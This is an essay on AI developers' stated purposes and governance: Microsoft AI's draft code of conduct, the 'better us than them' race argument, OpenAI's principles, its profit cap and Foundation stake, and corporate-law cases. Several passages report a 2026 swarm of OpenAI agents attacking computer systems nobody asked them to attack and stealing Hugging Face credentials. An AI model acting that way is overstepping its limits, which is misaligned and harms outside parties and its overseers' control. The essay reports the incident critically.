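The code of conduct is better evidence that the purpose matters. Microsoft AI opened a six-week public consultation on the 37-page draft in September 2026, ten months after the essay. Its single overriding objective is that humans must retain meaningful control over AI, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Several of the rules follow naturally from that:

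- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors.
- When a model works on its own, it must stop at an agreed point and may not restart without fresh permission.
- If it can complete a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail at the task.

Yang also reports that Microsoft is willing to give up some generality, autonomy or capability for safety and control. This is much closer to a usable purpose than "benefit humanity", because an engineer could test whether a model meets it.

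Some of the exclusions would cost money. The draft rules out sexually explicit content, which people will pay for, and opposes training models to imitate consciousness, though this might make a companion more attractive. The second restriction fits views that Suleyman held before he founded the team. His earlier essay, *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, already called his humanist approach a "clear north star" for designing products. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he later attacked Anthropic's training of Claude, saying it could make AI impossible to control. So the purpose probably describes a conviction that already guided him, and writing it down may have added little.

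But when Microsoft published the draft, it was not yet using it to train its models. A revised version, due towards the end of 2026, will guide development from 2027, so any restraint in models released before then must have another source. The timetable is also tight, because Suleyman expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*.

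The code also applies only to models from Microsoft AI and, as Hennis notes, not to other developers' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. This is understandable, since Microsoft can't retrain another company's model, but it could refuse to offer models that break its rules. Under the current draft, Microsoft can restrict its own models and still earn money from customers who prefer a less restricted one.

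Most of this conduct also has a commercial explanation. *Microsoft AI says it'll make superintelligent AI that won't be terrible* (The Verge, November 2025) notes that a new deal with OpenAI had just freed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently. According to *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), Microsoft has positioned its in-house models as an alternative to the OpenAI technology it had relied on for years. The deal explains why the team started when it did, and the wish to depend less on OpenAI explains why it builds general models. Even the rules about control make commercial sense, because few businesses want software that hides what it has done or keeps running after they tell it to stop.

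Suleyman told the news site Axios that development could go more slowly if necessary, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace days earlier, and Altman and Musk had quickly agreed. Leaders with quite different missions were saying much the same thing, so Microsoft's purpose can't be the main reason it is prepared to slow down.

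Cancelling a product or delaying a release, and citing the purpose as the reason, would be much stronger evidence, but Microsoft AI has no well-known example of either. The purpose's clearest effect so far is on the draft code, which will start to matter when Microsoft trains a model under it. If that model does worse than a rival's because it stops to ask permission, and Microsoft sells it without changing that behavior, Suleyman will have a good answer to people who think the purpose doesn't affect what the company does.

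## The argument that a grand purpose can do harm

A mission can do harm by leading people to do dangerous work that they would otherwise refuse. A business that cared only about profit would struggle to explain to its engineers why they should build something that might kill everyone, but one with a mission can tell them that the world will be safer if they build it first.

### "Better us than them"

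In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The two men and several others founded OpenAI that year. Musk was afraid that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", as he put it in a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes.

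By 2023 Musk had left OpenAI and started xAI. He and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hagy (2023) describes them as racing each other, for that reason, to build a superintelligence that served human interests. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, reasons similarly. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values the company wants its model to have, Askell and Carlsmith call its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI "is coming regardless", they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

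The argument needs three premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. We will be more careful than whoever would lead in our place.
3. Our taking part won't speed up the others so much that it cancels the benefit of our care.

Altman's confidence in 2015 that nobody could stop AI was a guess. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. The belief that AI can't be stopped is more plausible now for a single company, since several others would carry on if it stopped, but this is partly because so many people have acted on that belief. The belief also ignores timing, since a company that brings a dangerous system forward by two years has done harm even if the system was coming anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks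 even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

Most developers think they are more careful than their rivals, and they can't all be right. Even a developer who is right may not be careful enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon objected to researchers seeing the hazards and continuing anyway because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He didn't think the companies' safety work was fake.

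Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

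The people who stayed and the man who left seem to have had similar views of the danger, but they disagreed about whether it was a reason to stop. Anyone who accepts the three premises can carry on at almost any level of danger, because the argument depends only on how developers compare. By this reasoning, a developer that would create a 25% chance of catastrophe should still try to lead if its rival would create a 30% chance. Amodei does set a limit. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

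### What happens when everyone reasons this way

The premise about speed can determine whether a careful newcomer reduces the risk of a catastrophe by joining. Suppose the risk is 10% if the newcomer stays out. If it joins, it has a one in three chance of taking the lead, which would cut the risk to 5%. Joining therefore lowers the overall risk to about 8.3%. But if its arrival also makes everybody hurry, and that raises all of these risks by a quarter, the overall risk becomes 10.4%, which is higher than if it had stayed out. In this example, joining makes the world safer only if the added hurry raises the risks by less than a fifth.

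Now suppose three newcomers join one after another. Each believes it is the careful one and ignores its effect on the others' speed, but all three are only as careful as the developer that was there before. Who leads therefore makes no difference to safety, and each arrival raises the risk by a quarter, from 10% to 12.5%, then 15.6%, then 19.5%. Together they nearly double the risk that each expected to reduce. None of them will leave, because each still thinks a less careful developer would then take the lead.

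The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the collective action problem that Suleyman described. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2019 paper that uses the same term for the race to the bottom on safety. The 2019 paper's first author, Amanda Askell, later became the main author of Claude's constitution.

The usual solution to such a problem is an agreement. Coxon is optimistic, and thinks agreements between American developers to slow down have become more viable (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Competition law is an obstacle, because a promise between rivals to pause development can look like a cartel restricting output. Felstead wants Congress or regulators to create explicit exemptions for cooperation on safety.

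Amodei answers differently in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says Anthropic plans to make rivals safer by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top", and denies that it is trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He believes Anthropic has lowered the risk from the whole industry this way.

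Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so his case depends on the good influence outweighing the extra speed. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, and he offers anecdotes about recruitment and his own judgement of the company's record. He also concedes in a footnote that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a developer could stay a little behind the frontier, accelerate the others less and keep some of its influence. Anthropic has moved slightly in that direction by delaying the training of its next model, but Karpf points out that the company was not worried enough to delay going public.

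Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, which is central to its mission. They may well be right, given what training costs. But if making money and building more powerful models both count as serving the mission, the mission will seldom rule out anything the company is tempted to do, which I think is the most serious problem with a mission of this kind.

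### When a purpose should change

A purpose can also do harm if it still binds people after they stop believing the reasons for it. If OpenAI's founders had made their early commitment to openness irrevocable, their successors would have had to keep a promise they thought reckless.

OpenAI now allows for changes to its principles. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists five: democratization (keeping power out of the hands of a few), empowerment (letting people use AI for their own ends), universal prosperity, resilience (working with others against new risks) and adaptability. Under adaptability, OpenAI says it will update its positions as it learns more and be open about "when, how, and why" its principles change. Altman can imagine periods when the company has to give up some empowerment for more resilience.

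Altman's example of learning is GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI hesitated to release its weights, the numbers that training produces, because it didn't know how they would affect society. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each one. The example supports caution as much as flexibility, because OpenAI could still release the weights after holding them back but could not have recalled them if the worry had proved correct.

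People who want hard commitments worry about promises that become hard to keep. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI and start helping it, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, notes that the new principles don't mention this promise and concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes too far, because the promise is still in the Charter. But Altman doesn't explain why he left it out, although he promises in the same document to explain such changes. The nearest equivalent in the new principles is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers on serious problems "before proceeding further", with no stated trigger.

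An organisation is probably learning if it can name something it has found out since making the promise, and if the new rule serves the original purpose better. Mission drift is more likely when the only new fact is that the promise has become costly. One change is seldom enough to tell the two apart, but if every revision leaves the company freer to earn money, outsiders should be suspicious. The Decoder reads the five principles as justifications for OpenAI's business decisions, and Altman does attribute the company's huge purchases of computing power to its belief in universal prosperity.

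Amodei's change of mind about slowing down looks more like learning. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026 he wanted to slow down, and he cited two developments since 2023: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Karpf notes, however, that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed the slowdown, and slowing everyone down may suit the leading company.

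### AGI as a shared goal

OpenAI has kept AGI in its mission while revising much else, and some researchers think it should drop AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term falsely suggests agreement. Researchers who say they are working towards AGI may have quite different systems in mind, and their definitions often conceal disagreements about what is worth having. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Someone who placed more value on unpaid care or scientific understanding would choose a different test.

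The paper also describes a "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A laboratory that set out to build AGI could postpone work that detecting one cancer earlier would require, such as choosing patients, deciding how many false alarms to accept and showing that people lived longer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore recommend many specific goals and want more disciplines and communities to help choose them.

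General models have since made rapid progress in programming, biology and mathematics, so generality may be a good route to many of those specific goals. But that doesn't make generality a good purpose, because somebody still has to choose which uses matter. If the field must have one unifying goal, the researchers propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is about as vague as the company missions.

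### The democratic objection

People disagree about what is beneficial partly because they hold different values, and no electorate has asked an AI company to settle those disagreements. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) applies this objection to the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. People in dozens of countries use Claude, but a team in San Francisco chose its values. Publishing those values lets people see them but doesn't make the team accountable to anyone who has to live with them. Abiri, a law professor, still calls the constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind and doesn't doubt the team's sincerity.

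Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when Anthropic asks, and could argue that this limits its own authority. But Anthropic wrote that limit and can change it. The constitution also doesn't cover some specialised models, and the company has confirmed that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it.

The companies accept much of the objection in principle. Altman writes that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, "not just" by AI labs, and Amodei writes that society must have a say, but neither statement gives anyone outside the companies a vote. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers in October 2026 that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions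 that could put ethical principles into practice. He thinks people already know many of the principles, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. If he is right, a body that could enforce OpenAI's five existing principles would help more than a sixth principle would.

Such institutions take years to build, and developers have to decide how their models behave now. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A model will behave in some way even if its company declines to choose its values, so where no law applies, a purpose the company has thought through is better than none. This justifies company authority only until legislators act. The gaps in the law are also easy to exaggerate. Karpf cites an argument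 by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

Elected governments can also ask for fewer limits. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. People who fear those uses may be glad that a private company had a purpose of its own. Abiri gives Anthropic credit for resisting, but thinks legislatures and treaties should settle such questions, so that the answer doesn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

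Developers can consult the public without waiting for a treaty, as Anthropic did in 2023. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to invite roughly 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI constitution. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning.

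The experiment is evidence against the complaint that public participation is impractical or would ruin the product. It is weaker as a source of a public mandate, because 1,000 Americans can't speak for users in other countries and Anthropic remained free to ignore them. Abiri finds no reference to the experiment in the 2026 constitution, and no sign that Anthropic used its lessons there. Abiri's alternatives include public bodies that interpret an AI constitution case by case, and rules that require developers to train their models on principles the public has helped to write. Under such rules, a developer that disliked the public's principles would have to persuade the public to change them.

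## What public benefit means and how it is shared out

The phrase "benefits all of humanity" in OpenAI's mission could mean at least four things:

1. AI makes people better off in total.
2. The gains are fairly distributed.
3. AI doesn't harm outsiders, meaning people who neither own it nor chose to use it.
4. The people affected have a say in how developers build and use it.

A developer could achieve any one of these and fail at the rest. When it set up its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI (2019) worried about "an out-of-control economy that grows without resulting in improvements to human lives", in which the total gain would be badly distributed. Some evidence supports that worry. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of research on AI and wellbeing in which about half of the studies were positive and half negative.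 They were most positive about income, health and cognitive abilities, and most negative about inequality, employment and social relationships. But the review counted researchers' opinions, so it doesn't measure how people's lives have changed.

O'Neill and colleagues want rich countries to stop treating economic growth as a goal and to treat AI as a commons, a resource that people share and govern together. But people who have little may benefit more from an unfair share of a large gain than from a fair share of a small one.

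People also disagree about what a fair share is. One view is that the gains should go to those in most need. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) instead emphasises what people contribute. Developers train models on text and pictures that people put online, usually without paying them. The article proposes building models from material that people willingly provide, as volunteers do for Wikipedia.

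Sharing an AI company's profits doesn't protect outsiders from harm its systems cause. One victim of the attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the agents stole some of the platform's internal credentials. Giving all of OpenAI's profits to the poor would not have prevented this.

Companies have found it easiest to offer people a say in how they give money away. Fortune (2026) reports that an advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta recommended that OpenAI's nonprofit consult communities extensively as it planned its grants. Such consultation could give a community influence over a local training scheme, but not over which model OpenAI releases next.

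### Cheap access and misuse

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at laboratory biology. The developer could charge $500 a month and check every customer's credentials, or charge $5 a month and let anyone sign up. Under the first option, a million users gain a total of $5 billion a year. Under the second, 100 million users, many of them in poor countries, gain a total of $12 billion a year. But a few of them use the model to make poisons, and the expected damage to other people is $4 billion a year.

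Open access produces more total benefit, $8 billion against $5 billion, and distributes it more widely. Someone who put protecting outsiders first would still choose the checks, because the 100 million users gain only $120 each while some of the people who are poisoned die. If the developer asked everyone affected, those people might prefer a third option, such as a low price with identity checks. All of these choices are compatible with benefiting humanity.

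Economists use "public good" in a different sense from all four of these meanings, for something that many people can use at once and that it is hard to exclude anyone from using, such as street lighting. A chatbot subscription fails both tests, since the company can cut off people who don't pay and every answer uses chips that could have served someone else, though it may still benefit the public. A model whose weights anyone can download is much closer to a public good, but this also makes it hard to stop people from using it to poison others.

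### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI first planned to share its gains by capping what each investor could receive. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later investors to accept lower multiples. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees.

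Feldman and colleagues quote an Observer article that called the cap "so high that it might as well not exist". This criticism is fair if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, since very few investments return 100 times the money. But the cap was most useful for a future in which AI does much of the world's work and its owners would otherwise collect much of the world's income.

The cap may also have been looser than it looked. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post on an internet forum, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, it would double in less than four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the post was written.

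Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that Altman said in May 2025 that a capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but no longer made sense. This is a weak reason to abolish a cap. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors' returns will never reach the cap, so it will cost them nothing. A better reason is that investors can choose among several developers and may prefer one that doesn't limit their returns. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, and its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares.

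### Comparing the cap with the stake

Whether the charity gained or lost from this exchange depends on the value of the company, *V*, and the most that all its investors together could receive under their caps, *C*. Under the old structure, the charity would get *V* − *C* if *V* was larger than *C*, and nothing otherwise. With 26% of the shares, it gets 0.26*V*. The two are equal when *V* = *C*/0.74, so the charity gains if *V* is lower than that and loses if it is higher.

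If *C* is $1 trillion, the charity would receive:

| Value of the company | With the cap | With a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is therefore better for the charity if OpenAI does fairly well, but the cap is much better if OpenAI does spectacularly well. The cap can be worth more on average even if spectacular success is unlikely. If OpenAI could only end up worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, a 4% chance of the higher value would be enough.

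The result depends heavily on *C*, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that they added up to about $272 billion. On that estimate, the cap becomes the better deal once the company is worth more than about $368 billion, and OpenAI was already worth about $500 billion when the restructuring closed. However, that valuation was based on future profits that OpenAI might never earn.

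The model leaves out several other things:

- It treats the whole value of the company as a single payment. In reality the money would arrive over many years, during which the caps might have risen.
- Under the old structure the charity also had a small stake of its own, about 2% according to reporting from 2023, so it would have received something even if investors never reached their caps.
- New investors change both sides of the comparison. Under the old structure each one added to *C*, and now each new share reduces the Foundation's percentage. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If OpenAI was worth $852 billion, that is about 23%, though both figures are rough.
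- It assumes that the company would be worth the same under either structure. If the cap had put off so many investors that OpenAI reached only $3 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the charity would have received $2 trillion with the cap and $2.6 trillion with the stake.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. That would take growth of almost 17% a year. OpenAI calls the possible payment "significant additional equity" but doesn't give the amount. In the $10 trillion case, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share of the company from 26% to 90% to match what the cap would have provided. It seems very unlikely that the other shareholders agreed to that.

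OpenAI's board took independent financial advice and approved the exchange unanimously. Outsiders can't check whether the price was fair without knowing the caps and the terms of the warrant. But the charity gave up most of its claim on an extreme success in return for a much more reliable claim on a moderate one. This may be sensible for a charity that wants to start spending, but it weakens the protection against a few investors owning the proceeds of AGI, which is the outcome the cap was best suited to prevent.

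### The clause about AGI

OpenAI also tried to limit what its largest investor could sell. A 2019 deal gave Microsoft a preferred position in commercialising OpenAI's technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company would license such technology to pay for its work on AGI, unless doing so was contrary to its mission. Microsoft had no rights to AGI itself, which OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

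The clause allowed the nonprofit to decide what to do with AGI, including whether to sell it, but didn't distribute anything to the public. The clause's value therefore depended on how well the nonprofit would have decided.

The two companies also needed to agree on when OpenAI had reached AGI. The Charter's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", is hard to apply in a contract. A 2023 agreement used a profit test instead, according to press reports collected in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under this test, the nonprofit would have had to wait until the technology could pay those investors in full before it counted as AGI.

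Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025). This was awkward because OpenAI had a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. The new agreement OpenAI (2025) published that month required an independent expert panel to verify any such announcement. It also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and widened them to cover models built after AGI. Reaching AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but Microsoft could have kept selling the most advanced models.

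In April 2026 the companies removed what was left of the clause. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would be non-exclusive and run until 2032, and that OpenAI would share revenue with it until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The Information reported that this total was $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026). The change may help customers, because OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company. But the contract no longer sets a point at which the technology becomes too important to treat as an ordinary product.

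### Windfalls and public funds

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a more general version of the profit cap called the Windfall Clause. A company that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if they exceeded a large fraction of the world's economic output. If the threshold was 1%, the company would owe nothing until its annual profits were more than $1 trillion, which no company has come close to making.

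The proposal depends on developers signing before anyone knows which of them will win, when each gives up little because it will probably never have to pay. A developer making a trillion dollars a year would have a strong reason to break the promise and plenty of lawyers to help, so the promise would have to be a binding contract that outsiders could enforce. No frontier developer has publicly signed such a contract. Like the profit cap, the proposal would do nothing about harm to people outside the company, and it would give the public a say only if the public helped to choose who receives the money.

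A government could instead own shares in AI companies on behalf of its people. Alaska has a similar fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. In October 2025, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among policies worth studying. OpenAI has since proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their shares.

At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If OpenAI became a $10 trillion company, the stake would be worth nearly $1,500 for each American. The government could spend the money on anything unless a law sent it to citizens, and people in other countries would have no claim on it. A national fund therefore distributes the benefit more fairly within one country, which is less than OpenAI promises in its mission.

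The source of the government's shares also matters. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not explained whether its 5% would be newly issued or come from existing holders such as the Foundation. If the Foundation supplied the shares, a charity meant to benefit all of humanity would be giving them to the US government, while OpenAI's private investors would give up none.

### What the Foundation has given away

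At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the business and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year.

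That ratio makes the Foundation look less generous than it was, because it started the year with only about $14 million on hand and didn't complete the restructuring until late October. It had given $7.6 million in 2024, according to OpenAI's tax return. Nearly all the money in 2025 went to 208 American organisations, for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans (Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025)). These are worthwhile causes, but they reach a small part of humanity. The programmes the Foundation announced in 2026 are broader in scope and include AI forecasting for farmers with small plots.

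The later promises are much larger. In March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*, an article on the Chinese business news site TMTPost. It has also committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", which means protecting people and institutions against the risks of AI. It set no deadline for this, and at $1 billion a year the spending would take 25 years.

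American private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, must distribute about 5% of their assets each year. As Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity. If the rule applied, the foundation would have to distribute more than $8 billion a year.

The OpenAI Foundation has good reasons not to spend $8 billion immediately. Its wealth is mostly on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) points out, and shares are harder to sell before a company is listed. The Foundation hired its first full-time employees only in March, and a new charity that rushed to spend billions would probably waste some of the money.

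But the stake's main advantage over the cap was that it provided money sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, the Foundation will have spent well under 1% of its assets by then.

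The grants also have to pay for things that wouldn't have happened otherwise. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. According to Not For Private Gain, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to support it with money from their businesses. If OpenAI's business would have paid anyway, the Foundation's grant saved shareholders money and added nothing to the public benefit.

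### A charity that profits from growth

Taylor wrote that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth. This is meant to be reassuring, since the profits will pay for cures and safety research. But the Foundation also oversees the business, and depending on the company's profits gives it a reason not to interfere with them.

In the earlier example of a model that finds flaws in software, shareholders would gain $3.1 billion more if the company sold the model immediately than if it waited for better safeguards. The Foundation owns 26% of the shares, so its part of that gain would be about $800 million, nearly twenty times what it gave away in 2025. Selling immediately would also raise outsiders' expected losses by $18 billion.

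Under OpenAI's rules, directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when making decisions about safety, and that includes the Foundation's interests as a shareholder. A director could still argue that $800 million for medical research would advance the mission, and might sincerely believe it. Other directors would find that argument harder to resist than an investor's wish for personal wealth.

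Not For Private Gain raises particular concern about the warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years. This condition could give the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. If the price had risen ninefold as the deadline approached, a delay of a few months for safety testing could cost the Foundation a very large sum.

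The profit cap didn't remove this problem. Once investors had reached their caps, every further dollar would have gone to the nonprofit, giving it a stronger financial motive than it has now. But investors would then have had nothing more to gain from pushing for growth, whereas now the investors, the employees with shares and the nonprofit all gain when the share price rises.

Anthropic's founders, who have pledged to give away most of their equity, could also be tempted to see a higher share price as a public benefit. Charities usually address this problem by selling the shares and investing in other things. The OpenAI Foundation could do that gradually and keep its power to appoint the company's directors, which comes from a separate class of stock. It would have more cash for grants and less reason to care about OpenAI's share price, but it would give up part of its claim on the enormous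 profits that the cap once reserved for it.

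## What shareholders can demand

The company Turing raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold and refused to lower it. Its chief executive, Martin Shkreli, said Delaware law required him to do everything he could to maximise his shareholders' financial return. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) reply that the law doesn't require this. They write that Shkreli could have left the price alone and defended that decision by citing the damage an increase would do to Turing's reputation.

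Executives often justify unpopular decisions, as Shkreli did, by claiming a duty to maximize profit for shareholders. This mistake matters in AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and a director who makes it may rush out a model to fulfil a duty that doesn't exist.

### Ford's dividend

In the year to July 1916, the Ford Motor Company made almost $60 million. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of it, had decided to stop paying special dividends, which had totaled $41 million since 1911. He planned to roughly double the plant, build a smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. He said his ambition was to "spread the benefits of this industrial system to the greatest possible number". The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued the company.

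Shareholders won a large dividend in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). The Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose how to pursue that profit, but they may not replace it with a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense.

The Dodges also wanted the court to stop the expansion, but the court refused. It explained that "the judges are not business experts" and that a bigger factory might pay off later. It ordered the dividend because Ford could have paid for the whole expansion and still had nearly $30 million in cash and bonds.

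Ford may not have been as selfless as he sounded. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, points out that the company made nearly all the popularly priced cars in America and needed a lot of cash to keep that monopoly. A radical union was organising its workers, and Ford had doubled their pay in 1914 partly to keep them on the assembly line. Admitting these motives in court would have damaged the brand with workers and customers. If Roe is right, Ford hurt his case by giving a public-spirited reason for a plan he could have defended as good business. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, calls it "mythmaking" to claim that shareholder primacy, the rule that managers must put shareholders' profit first, has always guided modern corporate law.

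### The business judgment rule

In practice, the business judgment rule gives directors a lot of freedom. Under this rule, courts don't second-guess business decisions that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest.

A Delaware court limited that freedom in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, had three shareholders. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster together held a large majority, and eBay held 28.4%. After eBay launched a rival site, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a rule that would heavily dilute the stake of anyone who bought 15% or more of the company. They said they wanted to protect Craigslist's public-service culture from a buyer who might commercialise the site after their deaths.

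The judge admired the craigslist directors' wish to serve communities but cancelled their poison pill. They ran a for-profit company and had taken eBay's money, he wrote. Directors of such a company must act to promote its value for stockholders, and the "Inc." in its name "has to mean at least that." He applied a stricter test than the business judgment rule because directors can use poison pills to protect their own power. Under the business judgment rule, a court would accept any rational judgment that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture would eventually benefit shareholders. He used that rule to uphold a change to board elections that kept eBay from choosing a director, although the same two men had adopted it on the same day as the poison pill.

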